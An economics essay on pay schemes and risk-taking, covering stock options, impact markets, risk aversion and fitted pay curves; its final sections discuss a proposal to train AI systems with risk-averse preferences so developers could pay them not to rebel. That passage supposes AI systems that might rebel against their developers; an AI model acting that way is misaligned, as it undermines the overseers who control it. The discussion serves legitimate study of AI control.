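A stock option gives an executive the right to buy a share later at a price set in advance. The executive gains the difference if the share price rises above that level and loses nothing if it falls below. This is the same payoff shape as a share of gains with a floor, and it could encourage risk-taking. But options also tie more of the executive's wealth to the share price, which could make a cautious executive avoid risk. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger.

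A simple comparison of companies doesn't settle the question either, because a board may grant more options when the company has promising risky projects. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, avoided this problem by using multi-year pay plans at American companies between 1992 and 2010. Some plans fix the value of the yearly grant for a cycle, typically two years, and the value tends to jump when a new cycle starts. They predicted the date of each jump from the length of the executive's previous cycle, so a renegotiation prompted by current conditions could not affect the predicted date. Grants grew about 15% more in the predicted years than in others.

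Their other method used plans that fix the number of options, so the grant becomes more valuable when the share price rises. They compared executives on these plans with executives on fixed-value plans after the same industry-wide returns, over which a single executive has little control. Both methods gave similar results, with a 10% increase in new options raising the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%. Volatility did not rise significantly in years when a new cycle was predicted to start but the grant stayed the same or fell, which makes it less likely that something else about the start of a cycle caused the increase.

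Shue and Townsend estimate that additional borrowing accounts for nearly half of the rise in volatility, and they found no statistically significant change in investment. Borrowing magnifies shareholders' gains and losses relative to their stake without requiring the company to find a better project, so the additional borrowing looks more like added noise than a switch from Safe to Bold. Chicago Booth's *Should you give your CEO stock options* reports Shue and Townsend's view that moderate increases in options may be effective in getting executives to take more risk. Their study supports that view, but volatility doesn't measure whether the additional risks were worth taking.

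### Buying good results after the fact

Impact markets apply outcome-based pay to charity. A project's founders fund the work by selling investors certificates, which are shares in the project's future credit or reward. If the project succeeds, a foundation buys the certificates from the investors. *Impact Markets* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical plan to end malaria in Senegal. Investors provide $1 million, the plan produces $5 million in benefits, and foundations then pay the investors $5 million.

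The investors have to predict which projects will work, so the foundation only has to recognise the successes afterwards. Suppose a quarter of such projects succeed and the rest achieve nothing. A foundation that can't tell them apart in advance spends an average of $4 million per success, while an investor who picks winners half the time spends $2 million. If the foundation pays the investor between $2 million and $4 million per success, it saves money and the investor makes a profit. The scheme can therefore pay for a strategy like Bold even if the foundation would have rejected it in advance.

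However, the price of a certificate cannot fall below zero. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022), a forum post, argues that investors may therefore fund projects that everyone expects to do harm. If foundations pay the full value of every good result, a certificate for Harmful is initially worth 15 to a risk-neutral investor, the same as one for Bold.

*Impact Markets* contains a similar example. A malaria project costs $1 million and has a 75% chance of producing $5 million in benefits, but a 25% chance of side effects that do $100 million of damage. On average it does about $21 million of harm, not counting its cost. Investors receive $5 million if it succeeds and nothing if it doesn't, so their expected return on $1 million is $3.75 million.

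Careful foundations can't prevent this by refusing to buy, because the certificate's price depends on whoever will pay most for it. Short sellers, who bet on a price falling, can't correct it either. As one commenter on the critics' post pointed out, a certificate with a 10% chance of being worth $1 million is worth $100,000 on average, however much damage the project may do, so anyone who bets on a lower price should expect to lose money.

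Defenders of the markets replied that shareholders in ordinary companies can also lose only what they invested, a limit usually justified on the grounds that people would otherwise fund too few new ventures. The critics answered that a company usually grows if its work is good and stops if it is bad, and that people it harms can sue. They worried more about projects that could cause lasting damage in a single attempt, such as dangerous virology experiments. The team behind one impact market also noted that prize contests reward success without charging for harm and don't routinely cause catastrophes. This suggests that the danger depends on which projects people can enter, though it doesn't show that a market open to dangerous projects would be safe.

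The team's main safeguard was to base payment on the impact that could have been foreseen. If a project achieves more than a well-informed person would have expected at the start, the foundation pays only for the expected impact. Harmful had an expected value of −6, so its certificates would be worth nothing even if it succeeded.

But this rule would also discourage Bold if the foundation applied it literally as a cap. A success would earn 15 instead of 50 and a failure would still earn nothing, so Bold would earn 4.5 on average, while Safe would earn 10. The foundation could avoid this by using the forecast only to decide whether a project qualifies, and then paying for the full result. Certificates for Bold would then be worth 15, those for Safe 10, and those for Harmful nothing.

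Either version brings back a form of method-based pay, because someone has to judge how the project looked before it began. The critics warned that hindsight makes a successful gamble look wiser than it was. They also expected many buyers to follow a simpler rule, such as buying whatever impact they like. Just one such buyer could make a bad project profitable. Denis Drescher, who designed the safeguard, wrote in a comment on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* that he was not confident that it and four other safeguards would be enough.

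### What happened to the schemes

Manifund, a charitable funding platform, was founded to create impact markets. Its account, *What happened to impact markets?*, describes an early round for forecasting projects. After that round, Manifund had to wait six months for results and turned to other kinds of grants. It concludes that small trials did not prove the idea, because skilled investors were scarce and the overhead was too high for the sums involved. It still favours impact markets in principle, but suggests that many founders could instead start ordinary companies, which can take investment and sell to nonprofit buyers.

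Optimism, a blockchain network, ran a larger scheme that rewarded useful software after the fact in its own currency, OP. In *Retro Funding S7*, cerv1.eth explained that voters in the season that ended in 2025 chose formulas for scoring measured results instead of voting on individual projects. Optimism's *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8* then recommended cutting the budget from 16 million OP to at most 5 million, partly because the scheme's long-run effectiveness was still unproven.

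Optimism instead paused the scheme. Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026) reports no new rounds between May 2025 and April 2026, and forecasts that the scheme will release no OP in the following year. Optimism had committed 81.4 million of the 859 million OP allocated. It says it wants to evaluate the spending so far and ensure future rewards serve its strategic priorities.

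Neither organisation blames harmful projects for the change, so their experience is weak evidence on whether the critics were right. It does show that people who start long projects in the hope of later payment also risk finishing after the buyer has stopped buying. If investors think there is only an even chance that a foundation will still be paying when Bold finishes, Bold's certificates are worth 7.5 instead of 15. Safe's are worth 10 if it finishes while the foundation is still buying.

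### Deposits and clawback

One commenter on the critics' post proposed that each project put up a deposit, which the funder would destroy if the project did more harm than good. If the funder pays the agent a tenth of gains, Harmful has an expected payoff to the agent of 1.5 before the deposit is counted, and a 70% chance of losing the deposit. Any deposit above 2.14 therefore makes Harmful worse for the agent than doing nothing. With a deposit of 3, the agent's expected payoff is −0.6, the same as if it shared losses.

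Rare disasters require far larger deposits. Suppose a strategy gains 50 with 99% probability and otherwise loses 10,000. Its expected value is −50.5, but the agent earns 5 for each success, or 4.95 on average. Only a deposit of more than 495 would deter the agent, and few people could raise about a hundred times their pay for a success. Agents usually can't buy the whole result in advance for the same reason.

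A deposit can also discourage Bold if the evaluator mistakes ordinary failures for harmful ones. If this happens in a quarter of Bold's failures and the deposit is 3, the agent loses 0.7 × 0.25 × 3 = 0.525 on average. This reduces the value of Bold to 0.975, making Safe the better choice. The commenter also warned that too large a deposit would discourage good but risky projects, and suggested starting low and raising the amount gradually. Another commenter expected traders to move to a rival market with no deposit. Others replied that foundations and charities would not follow them, leaving the rival market without buyers.

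Clawback means taking back pay the agent has already received. An agent who has earned 5 from an earlier success can repay 3 when Harmful fails, so Harmful is worth −0.6 to that agent, who avoids it. An agent who has no money to repay, because they are new, have spent their earnings or have lost them to earlier clawbacks, still expects 1.5 from Harmful. Clawback can also cover harm that emerges after a project has apparently succeeded, by which time the principal may have returned a deposit.

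Impact markets could achieve something similar by reducing a person's rewards for good projects if they also took part in a harmful one. The commenter who suggested this noted that funders would have to commit to it in advance. The reduction would have no effect on someone who planned to take part in only one project.

### Insurance and screening

A project could also buy insurance that pays for any harm it causes. If the insurer knows the odds, the fair premium for Harmful is 0.7 × 30 = 21. Its certificates are worth only 15, so no sensible investor would fund it. The premium for Bold is zero. The investor's expected profit before other costs is then the project's expected value, 15 for Bold and −6 for Harmful, as if the investor bore the losses directly.

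The project has to buy the insurance before the outcome is known. Commenters on the critics' post discussed a project with an even chance of saving one life or killing two. If its founder needs insurance only when selling the certificates after a success, there is no harm left to insure against, and the premium will be close to zero. Few founders would buy insurance at the start if they didn't yet expect to sell certificates.

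With insurance, the foundation only has to assess harm after it happens, while the insurer has to predict it and loses money if the premium is too low. An insurer that doesn't understand Bold may still charge too much. If it believes Bold has more than a one-in-six chance of losing 30, it will charge more than 5, and the investor will prefer Safe. Insurers also have limited liability, so one that can pay out at most 1,000 has no more reason to worry about a loss of a million than about a loss of 1,000. Competition might eventually bankrupt insurers that are too optimistic, but a commenter doubted this would help much with catastrophes so rare that no insurer has experience of them.

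Screening is meant to exclude harmful projects before they start. *Impact Markets* suggests that a market could refuse to list them, though the people who run it would need good judgement. But the essay also suggests that possible bad effects may be easier to spot than success is to predict. In the running example, the screener only has to know whether a failure leaves the principal with 0 or −30. A screener who wrongly gives Bold a 10% chance of success would still approve it, because Bold cannot do harm. Investors who know the true odds could then decide whether to fund it.

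A strict screen would also reject some good projects. A rule against any possible loss would reject a strategy with an even chance of bringing in 100 or losing 5, even though its expected value is 47.5. To approve this strategy but not Harmful, the screener would have to weigh the size and probability of the loss against the gain, which requires much of the knowledge that outcome-based pay was supposed to make unnecessary.

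Founders can also change a project after the screener has approved it. The critics described people who launch something safe and later add a gamble to it. The impact market's team answered that a certificate covers only the project in its description, and that certificates suit a finished article or paper better than an open-ended organisation. This limits what founders can add later, but it also excludes many of the projects whose founders most need the freedom to change their methods.

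## How risk aversion changes the choice

An agent who bears a share of every loss has no reason to choose Harmful, and risk aversion makes Harmful even less attractive. But risk aversion also makes Bold less attractive, to a degree that depends on the agent's share of the result. A larger share can lead an agent who would have chosen Bold to choose Safe instead.

### How a larger share can make an agent more cautious

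Economists often model a risk-averse agent as having constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. The agent's utility from pay w is 1 − exp(−a·w), where a larger a means stronger risk aversion. Utility stays below 1 however much the agent earns.

Under linear pay of f + s·x, Safe gives the agent a utility of 1 − exp(−a·f)·exp(−10·a·s). Bold gives an expected utility of 1 − exp(−a·f)·(0.7 + 0.3·exp(−50·a·s)). Both contain the factor exp(−a·f), so the fixed amount doesn't affect the choice. The agent takes Bold if

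0.7 + 0.3·exp(−50·a·s) < exp(−10·a·s).

Only the product a·s matters here, so doubling the agent's share has the same effect as doubling their aversion to risk. Let y = exp(−10·a·s). The agent is indifferent when y + y² + y³ + y⁴ = 7/3, which gives y ≈ 0.796, or a·s ≈ 0.023. The agent chooses Bold when a·s is below that value.

For an agent with a coefficient of 0.1, the limit is a share of about 23%.

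| Agent's share | Pay from Safe | Expected pay from Bold | Certainty equivalent of Bold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.5 | 1.26 | Bold |
| 20% | 2 | 3 | 2.10 | Bold |
| 30% | 3 | 4.5 | 2.65 | Safe |
| 50% | 5 | 7.5 | 3.22 | Safe |
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 3.54 | Safe |

With Bold, a larger share raises the agent's pay only in the three cases in ten in which it succeeds, when they already have plenty and value extra money least. Even an unlimited reward for success would make Bold worth no more than 3.57 to this agent, while the pay from Safe keeps rising with the share.

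A principal who tries to make this agent less timid by tying more of its pay to results would make the problem worse. If the agent buys the whole result, which is the classic remedy for weak effort, it will choose Safe.

The principal can't cut the share too far, because the agent needs a reason to work. Suppose each strategy takes effort worth 2. With a share below about 18.5%, neither strategy is worth the effort and the agent does nothing. Between 18.5% and 23%, the agent works and chooses Bold. If the effort is worth more than about 2.3, any constant share large enough to get the agent to work also makes them choose Safe.

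Pratt's approximation avoids the exponentials by subtracting a·s²·σ²/2 from expected pay. Expected pay grows with s and the penalty grows with s², so a large enough share always makes the penalty decisive. Under this approximation, Bold beats Safe when

s < 2Δμ/(a·Δσ²),

where Δμ and Δσ² are the differences in expected value and variance between the two strategies. Here these are 5 and 525, so a·s has to be below 0.019, which is a share of 19% for the agent in the table. The approximation makes the agent look too cautious because variance counts Bold's rare large gain as if it were as unwelcome as an equally large loss. Adding a term for this asymmetry raises the limit to 0.022, close to the exact answer.

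The same CARA agent can look almost risk-neutral over small sums and extremely cautious over large ones. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to have roughly CARA preferences over money, so that developers could pay them not to rebel. In one of its examples, an agent with a coefficient of one in a million per dollar is about indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. Yet the same agent would prefer a 51% chance of $4 million to a 50% chance of any sum, however large. An agent who takes sensible risks with small projects may therefore refuse equally good odds on a big one.

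### Savings and fixed pay

In the CARA model, a rich agent and a poor one make the same choice. But Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, cites experiments and studies of personal investments suggesting that people tend to become more willing to take a given gamble as they get richer.

Suppose an agent receives half of the result, and their utility is the square root of their total wealth, including savings and fixed pay. With 3 in savings, Safe gives a utility of √8, or 2.83, and Bold gives an expected utility of 0.3 × √28 + 0.7 × √3, or 2.80, so the agent chooses Safe. With 4 in savings, the figures are 3 and 3.02, so the agent chooses Bold. The agent switches from Safe to Bold at about 3.6 in savings.

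A fixed payment of 1 is therefore enough to change the square-root agent's choice, although it would make no difference to a CARA agent. The square-root agent also becomes more cautious if a run of failures uses up their savings. A smaller share makes them more willing to choose Bold. With a share of 10%, they need savings of only 0.72 to do so.

### Losses that weigh more than gains

An agent may also refuse Bold because of loss aversion. A loss-averse person compares their pay with a reference point, such as what they expected to earn, and minds falling short of it more than they enjoy exceeding it by the same amount.

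Suppose a loss-averse agent takes the pay from Safe as its reference point and is otherwise risk-neutral. Bold pays 40 more than Safe with probability 0.3 and 10 less with probability 0.7, so the expected gain is 12 and the expected loss is 7. The agent refuses Bold if it weighs losses more than 12/7 (about 1.7) times as heavily as equal gains.

The agent's share multiplies both the gain and the loss, so it doesn't affect this comparison. Cutting the share from 50% to 10% would persuade the CARA agent in the table to try Bold, but not this one. Changing the reference point might work, because if this agent thinks of earning nothing as normal, Bold contains no losses and they choose it.

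### Probabilities that agents misjudge

People also tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and medium and large ones as smaller. Economists model this with rank-dependent utility. For a gamble with two results, the model gives the better result a weight w(p) instead of its true probability p, and the worse result a weight of 1 − w(p).

An otherwise risk-neutral agent still chooses Bold as long as they treat its 0.3 chance of success as more than 0.2. The distortion is a bigger problem with long shots. A 5% chance of 150 has an expected value of 7.5, below Safe's 10, but an agent who treats 5% as 10% values the gamble at 15 and chooses it over Safe. Someone who gambles on a long shot may therefore be bad at judging rare events and have no particular liking for risk.

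A principal can exploit the way agents distort probabilities. *Incentive contracts when agents distort probabilities* (González-Jiménez, 2024) compared a piece rate with contracts under which pay depended on performance only with a set probability and was otherwise unrelated to it. All the contracts cost the same on average. Participants performed better than under the piece rate when the probability was 10%, but there was no difference at 30% or 50%.

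The experiment also measured participants' attitudes to money and to probability. Their utility was roughly linear, but they distorted probabilities strongly, and this distortion fully accounted for the better performance at 10%. The advantage disappeared at 30%, which is Bold's chance of success. But the participants chose how hard to work, and the risk came from the contract, so the experiment does not show whether they would have picked a risky method of working.

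### A laboratory test of risk and incentives

In the standard theory, giving a risk-averse agent a larger share of output gets more effort from them, but it also makes their pay depend more on luck, and the principal has to compensate them for that risk. If effort of e costs the agent ψ·e² and adds proportionally to output, the principal's best share is about 1/(1 + 2ψ·a·V), where a is the agent's risk aversion and V is the variance of the luck. With ψ at 0.5 and a at 0.1, the best share is 50% when V is 10 and 25% when V is 30.

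This trade-off has been hard to find in data from real workplaces. Prendergast's explanation is that companies often pay for results in uncertain settings because they don't know what to tell the agent to do. Laboratory results are mixed too. In *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives* (2019), Corgnet and Hernan-Gonzalez found that adding noise to output lowered the piece rate by 8.1%. Chowdhury and Karakostas found a 12.7% drop in a 2020 experiment, where theory predicted a drop of a third. In a 2021 experiment, Dohmen and colleagues did not find that participants facing risk asked for weaker incentives.

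Corgnet, Hernan-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Against the Odds!*, removed most of the features that could have hidden the effect. Their 237 participants, recruited through a French laboratory and tested online, did not negotiate with anyone or perform a tiring task. Each considered 30 contracts that paid a fixed amount plus 30%, 50% or 70% of output, which included a random shock that averaged zero. The software chose the most profitable level of effort. For each contract, participants stated the smallest fixed amount that would make them prefer the contract to a guaranteed 10 euros. One of their 30 decisions, drawn at random, determined their pay.

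The contracts came in pairs that differed only in the size of the shock. A larger shock left expected pay unchanged, so a risk-neutral person would ask for the same fixed amount for both. Participants asked for more with the larger shock in 50% of the 3,555 comparisons, for the same amount in 31%, and for less in 20%. The average amount they asked for was higher with the larger shock for every combination of share and odds.

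Raising the share by ten percentage points had a similar effect, making a participant about nine percentage points more likely to demand extra pay for bearing risk. On average, participants were attracted to risk only when the share was 30%, the shock was the smaller of the two, and the chance of a favourable shock was a third or less. A small share of Bold is much like that case.

Corgnet and colleagues attribute this pattern to two opposing effects. When little money is at stake, people overweight the small chance of a good result and want to gamble. As the stakes grow, the diminishing value of money outweighs this effect. This would also explain why participants asked for more pay with a larger shock in 60% of the cases where they had been willing to pay for the smaller one. Under ordinary expected utility, someone who likes risk should ask for less. Rank-dependent utility best described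 160 participants, compared with 66 for expected utility and 11 for a model based on variance and skewness.

The experiment supports the claim that a larger share makes people more averse to the risk in their pay, but it is limited evidence about Bold because participants priced contracts and never chose a strategy. The sums were also small, and the estimates don't carry over to salaries. The average CARA coefficient was 0.0038 per euro cent. Taken literally, this would make a coin flip between nothing and any prize, however large, worth less than 2 euros.

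### Convex pay and the cautious agent

Stephen Ross showed in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness* (2004) that no pay scheme, not even a convex one such as stock options, makes every agent who maximises expected utility more willing to take risks.

Pratt's measure of risk aversion can be applied to the agent's utility as a function of the result instead of the pay. If w(x) is the pay for a result x, and A is the agent's aversion to risk at that level of pay, the measure becomes

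A·w′(x) − w″(x)/w′(x).

Here w′ is the slope of the pay curve, and w″ is the rate at which the slope increases. For linear pay and a CARA agent, the measure equals a·s, the product that determined the choice between Safe and Bold. Convex pay has a positive w″, which lowers the measure. But if the scheme also makes pay steeper, the first term rises and can outweigh the second. If the agent isn't CARA, the scheme can also change A by making the agent richer or poorer.

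The CARA agent with a coefficient of 0.1 and a share of 20% chooses Bold. If the principal adds options that pay 40% of the portion of the result above 5, pay from Safe doubles to 4. Pay from a successful Bold rises from 10 to 28, but Bold's certainty equivalent rises only to 3.31, so the agent switches to Safe. If the options instead pay only on the portion above 10, Safe still pays 2 and Bold's certainty equivalent is 3.25, so the agent stays with Bold. The options encourage the agent to choose Bold only if they add little to the pay from Safe.

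Loss aversion gives companies another reason to use options. Review of Finance's *How Important Are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?* describes research in which realistic levels of loss aversion among chief executives explain the options companies grant, because options protect against losses. Ross's result means that convexity alone doesn't guarantee more risk-taking. It doesn't imply that options usually fail to increase it, and the companies in Shue and Townsend's study had more volatile shares after their executives received larger grants.

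Convex pay is also an expensive way to motivate effort if the agent dislikes variance. *Aversion to the variability of pay and optimal incentive contracts* (Chaigneau, 2010) studies an agent whose effort raises the expected result but does not change the symmetric luck around it. With convex pay, working harder moves the agent onto a steeper part of the pay curve, where the same luck causes larger swings in pay, and this discourages effort.

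Chaigneau's proof replaces the convex pay curve with a concave one that has the same average slope and the same variance of pay. Under the concave curve, extra effort makes pay more stable, so the incentive is stronger than it needs to be. The principal can flatten the curve until effort returns to its old level, and then has less risk to compensate the agent for.

But the agent in this model cannot choose a riskier method. Concave pay falls most steeply for the worst results, and Bold produces its worst result seven times in ten. For example, a wage of 3 with a fine of 2 for any result below 5 pays an agent 3 for Safe and at most 3 for Bold. The cheapest way to get a cautious agent to work hard can therefore be a bad way to get them to try Bold.

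### Repeating the gamble

It seems natural to reassure a cautious agent that failures will average out over many attempts. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson described offering some colleagues a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would take a hundred such bets. A series of a hundred bets gains $5,000 on average and loses money only about once in 2,300 times.

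Samuelson argued that accepting the series was a mistake for anyone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. Such a person would refuse the last bet, whatever had happened before. The second-to-last bet then becomes the last, so they would refuse that too, and so on back to the first.

A CARA agent meets this condition exactly, because their choices don't depend on wealth. In the calculation for Bold, making n independent attempts raises both sides of the inequality to the nth power and doesn't change the comparison. At a share of 50%, one attempt at Bold is worth 3.22 to the agent in the table, and a hundred are worth 322. A hundred attempts at Safe pay 500, so the agent refuses the Bold series even though it would pay more than Safe about 98% of the time. Their utility is close to its ceiling at these sums, so they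 gain almost nothing from earning 750 instead of 500 and care mostly about the roughly 1% of cases in which they earn less than 500.

Agents who become less cautious as their wealth grows can react differently, as Samuelson acknowledged in a footnote. The square-root agent with 3 in savings refuses a single attempt at Bold. With two projects, the agent chooses Bold for both, because two attempts at Bold give a utility of 3.73 and two at Safe give 3.61. The second project makes the risk on the first easier to accept, since either strategy can add to the agent's wealth.

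This reassurance is weaker when the alternative is to do nothing. For one common utility function with decreasing risk aversion, Whelan calculated that a person needs wealth of $299 to accept one of the $200 bets, $338 to accept two and $520 to accept five. More bets make the offer less attractive to someone poor, because the worst possible loss grows and there is no safe income to offset it. Whelan excluded bets that could take people's wealth below zero. He also describes Christian Gollier's result that people who can stop whenever they like may accept a bet as part of a series that they would refuse on its own, since they can continue after wins and quit after losses.

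Whelan thinks the colleague was probably loss-averse, which would make his answer reasonable given his preferences. An agent for whom losses weigh twice as much as gains refuses one attempt at Bold, because the average gain of 12 is less than twice the average loss of 7. If the agent compares the total from two attempts at Bold with the total from two at Safe, the average gain is 19.8, slightly more than twice the average loss of 9.8, so the agent accepts. If the agent judged each project separately, they would refuse both. A principal could therefore make this agent bolder by reporting and paying for results once a year instead of after every project, without changing the share.

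### Dividing the gamble

Samuelson pointed out that an insurer doesn't reduce its total risk by insuring more ships, because the range of possible losses grows with every ship. Dividing the risk among more owners protects each of them. The colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1, each with the same odds as the original bet and a hundredth of its size.

Agents can divide Bold in the same way. Suppose several CARA agents with a coefficient of 0.1 each run one project, receive half of its result, and split their combined pay equally. Alone, each would value Bold at 3.22 and choose Safe, which pays 5. In a group of two, each would value Bold at 4.82 and still choose Safe. In a group of three, the value rises to 5.58, enough to make Bold the better choice. In a group of a hundred, it is 7.43, nearly the full expected pay of 7.5. An agent running a hundred projects alone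 would still refuse Bold, because the gain comes from sharing the pay.

The same division lets a company with many shareholders rank projects by expected value, since each shareholder bears so little of any one project.

For agents, however, pooling also weakens the incentive to work. In the group of three, each agent receives only a sixth of what their own project brings in, and attempting Bold adds 1.86 to the agent's certainty equivalent. If the attempt takes effort worth 2, each agent would prefer to do nothing and collect a share of what the other two bring in, unless the group can tell who is working.

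## Pay schemes that lead a risk-averse agent to choose by expected value

A principal can let each agent bear its own risk, rather than having agents pool their pay, and shape the pay curve to offset the agent's risk aversion. To do this, the principal sets payments so that the agent's utility from them, rather than their amount, rises linearly with the result.

Let w(y) be the payment for a result y. If u(w(y)) = k + β·y, where k is any constant and β is positive, the agent's expected utility from a strategy is k + β·E[y]. The agent then ranks strategies by expected value, however cautious they are about money. For a CARA agent with k at zero, solving the equation for the payment gives

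w(y) = −(1/a)·ln(1 − β·y).

With a at 0.1 and β at 0.01, the payments are as follows.

| Result | Payment | Utility of the payment |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | −2.62 | −0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 6.93 | 0.50 |

The agent gets a utility of 0.10 from Safe, an expected utility of 0.15 from Bold and an expected utility of −0.06 from Harmful. Each figure is one hundredth of the strategy's expected value, so the agent ranks the options as the principal does, with doing nothing between Safe and Harmful.

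The curve bends only slightly, with the agent receiving 10.5% of a result of 10 and 13.9% of a result of 50. In Pratt's measure applied to results, the increase in slope exactly cancels the agent's risk aversion. Because the principal has fitted the curve to one particular agent, this is consistent with Ross's finding that no pay scheme makes every agent more willing to take risks.

A constant share of a tenth also leads this agent to choose Bold, but the agent still turns down some gambles that are better than Safe on average. A gamble on 50 is better on average if it succeeds more than 20% of the time, but under this share the agent takes it only if the chance is at least 24.2%. The bend in the fitted scheme also lets the principal offer stronger incentives. If each strategy takes effort worth 3, no constant share gets this agent to attempt Bold. The principal's best constant share is then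 30%, under which the agent chooses Safe and the principal keeps 7. With β at about 0.0173, the fitted scheme pays about 20 for a result of 50, which is just enough to make the agent willing to attempt Bold, and the principal keeps 9 on average.

The scheme makes the agent rank strategies by what they bring in before pay, but risky strategies cost the principal slightly more in pay. With β at 0.01, a gamble with a 20.5% chance of 50 brings in 10.25 on average and leaves the principal with 8.83, while Safe leaves 8.95. The agent still takes the gamble, but the principal loses only 0.12 on average because pay is a small part of the result here.

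### What the principal must know about the agent

A principal who misjudges the agent's risk aversion will bend the pay curve too much or too little. The table shows the lowest chance of success at which different CARA agents prefer a gamble on 50 to Safe. For an agent choosing by expected value, this threshold is always 20%.

| Agent's true coefficient | Constant share of a tenth | Scheme fitted to a coefficient of 0.1 |
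|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 20% | 15.2% |
| 0.05 | 22.0% | 17.5% |
| 0.1 | 24.2% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 28.7% | 25.3% |

The fitted scheme still does better than the constant share if the agent is more cautious than the principal thought, but it encourages bad gambles if the agent is less cautious. A risk-neutral agent would even prefer Harmful, which pays them 0.24 on average, to doing nothing. With linear pay, misjudging the agent's attitude to risk can at worst leave them too timid, provided they aren't risk-loving.

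For most utility functions, the principal must also know the agent's wealth. An agent with no savings whose utility is the square root of wealth should receive a payment proportional to the square of the result, such as 1 for a result of 10 and 25 for a result of 50. If this agent secretly has savings of 3, the same payments make them prefer a 7.6% chance of 50 to Safe, although the gamble yields only 3.8 on average.

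CARA agents are easier to pay correctly, because their choices don't depend on their savings or on unrelated risks they face. Forethought gives this as one reason for wanting AI systems to have CARA preferences, and notes that only CARA and risk-neutral agents have this property. People probably aren't CARA, so an employer would have to revise an employee's pay curve as the employee grew richer.

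### Rare successes, losses and side bets

A CARA agent's utility can never reach 1, so β multiplied by the best possible result has to stay below 1. With β at 0.01, the payment grows without limit as the result approaches 100. A larger possible result requires a smaller β, which reduces the incentives for ordinary work. If the agent might bring in 5,000, for example, β has to be below 0.0002, and the payment for Safe falls to at most 0.02.

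Raising the payment for a rare success can't make up for this. No prize can make a one-in-a-hundred chance worth more than 0.10 to this agent. If the attempt takes effort worth more than that, the agent won't make it, even if success would bring in 5,000. Even below such a limit, the payment needed can be very expensive. If Bold took effort worth 3.5, the principal would have to pay about 42 for a success and would keep 2.5 on average, compared with 6.5 if it paid for Safe.

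Like linear pay, the scheme has to charge the agent for losses. If the agent has no savings, a fixed payment of 2.62 keeps their pay from falling below zero. Doubling a charge more than doubles how much a cautious agent minds it, so the charges grow more slowly than the losses. For a worst loss of 300, the fixed payment would have to be 13.9, less than half the 30 needed under linear pay of a tenth of the result.

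The scheme can fail if the agent makes side bets. If an insurer will swap any uncertain payment for its average, the agent cares only about average pay. It then behaves like the risk-neutral agent in the table and finds Harmful just as attractive. Pooling has a similar effect. Four CARA agents who secretly split their pay equally would each find Harmful slightly better than doing nothing. The principal therefore needs the agent to bear exactly the risk that the scheme assumes.

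### Paying a cautious AI to take risks for someone else

Forethought argues that an AI can be risk-averse only about resources it controls for itself, and that a developer can design the AI's payments so that it acts risk-neutrally with the developer's wealth. Forethought compares the AI to a hedge fund trader. Most traders are risk-averse about their own wealth, but their employers want them to be closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money and structure salaries and bonuses accordingly.

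The comparison makes the idea plausible, but it doesn't show that employers choose the right pay curve. A bonus that can't fall below zero rewards a trader for choosing Harmful as well as Bold.

For work that produces a series of results, Forethought derives a rule that makes each payment depend on what the agent has already accumulated. A principal could instead apply the formula above to each result separately, but this is exact only when the results are independent. For two results, the agent's total utility would be β·(y₁ + y₂) − β²·y₁·y₂, and the last term makes the agent avoid projects that tend to succeed together. Forethought's rule removes this term.

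Let A be the agent's wealth before a payment and r the latest result. The payment P has to raise the agent's utility by exactly β·r:

u(A + P) − u(A) = β·r.

When these increases are added up over the whole job, every intermediate utility cancels. Final utility equals initial utility plus β times the total result, so the agent ranks ways of working by the expected total. For a CARA agent, the equation gives

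P = −(1/a)·ln(1 − β·r·exp(a·A)).

Forethought's full version also discounts later payments and results. Suppose an agent with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.1 starts from zero and β is 0.005. A first success worth 50 pays 2.88, and a second pays 4.05. The second payment must be larger because the agent now values extra money less. The principal doesn't need to know a CARA agent's initial savings, since a mistake about them only changes the scale of β. Forethought notes that the rule works only if developers cap both the results and the accumulated pay and choose a small enough β. It also notes that a negative payment means a fine.

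Forethought wants to produce a CARA agent through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, so it uses the rule in reverse. If the developer leaves the reward unchanged but also pays the model by this rule, with r as the reward, the behaviour that earns the most reward on average is also what a CARA agent would choose for the money. But because both criteria rank behaviours identically, the developer can't tell from good performance in training whether the model has come to care about the money or only about the reward.

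Critics of the proposal objected that an AI running a company with enormous resources would have to take risks, and that caution would get in the way. Forethought answers this in principle by distinguishing the AI's money from the company's, but the stakes for the AI may be tiny. Forethought's main example is an AI with a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar. If that AI's decisions could bring in up to $1 billion, β has to be below one in a billion. A decision that brings in $1 million more on average is then worth about 10 cents to the AI if it has earned nothing so far.

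Whether 10 cents is enough depends on what else the AI cares about. Forethought argues that a utility function describes choices between gambles, not how hard an agent will work for a given sum, and that developers could probably train an AI to work equally hard whether it is rich or poor. If the AI has no other preference about the decision, 10 cents is enough. But even a slight preference for a familiar method could outweigh the 10 cents.

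Another objection was that payment can only buy work as good as the principal can measure, which is a serious limit for research that nobody can yet evaluate. Forethought suggests auditing some of the work in depth, or promising to pay once the principal can judge it. With a delayed promise, there is a risk that the principal won't pay. If that risk is the same for every result, it reduces all the expected utilities by the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change. But a principal may be more tempted to break a large promise than a small one. In the running example, an agent who is sure of receiving the 1.05 for Safe will choose Bold only if they see at least a two-thirds chance that the principal will pay the promised 6.93.

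Some critics also doubted that an AI trained on small gambles would be as cautious with much larger ones. Forethought reports that in its initial experiments on language models, risk aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly. If the AI's risk aversion differed at larger stakes, the developer's pay curve would be fitted to the wrong level of risk aversion.

### Paying in lottery tickets

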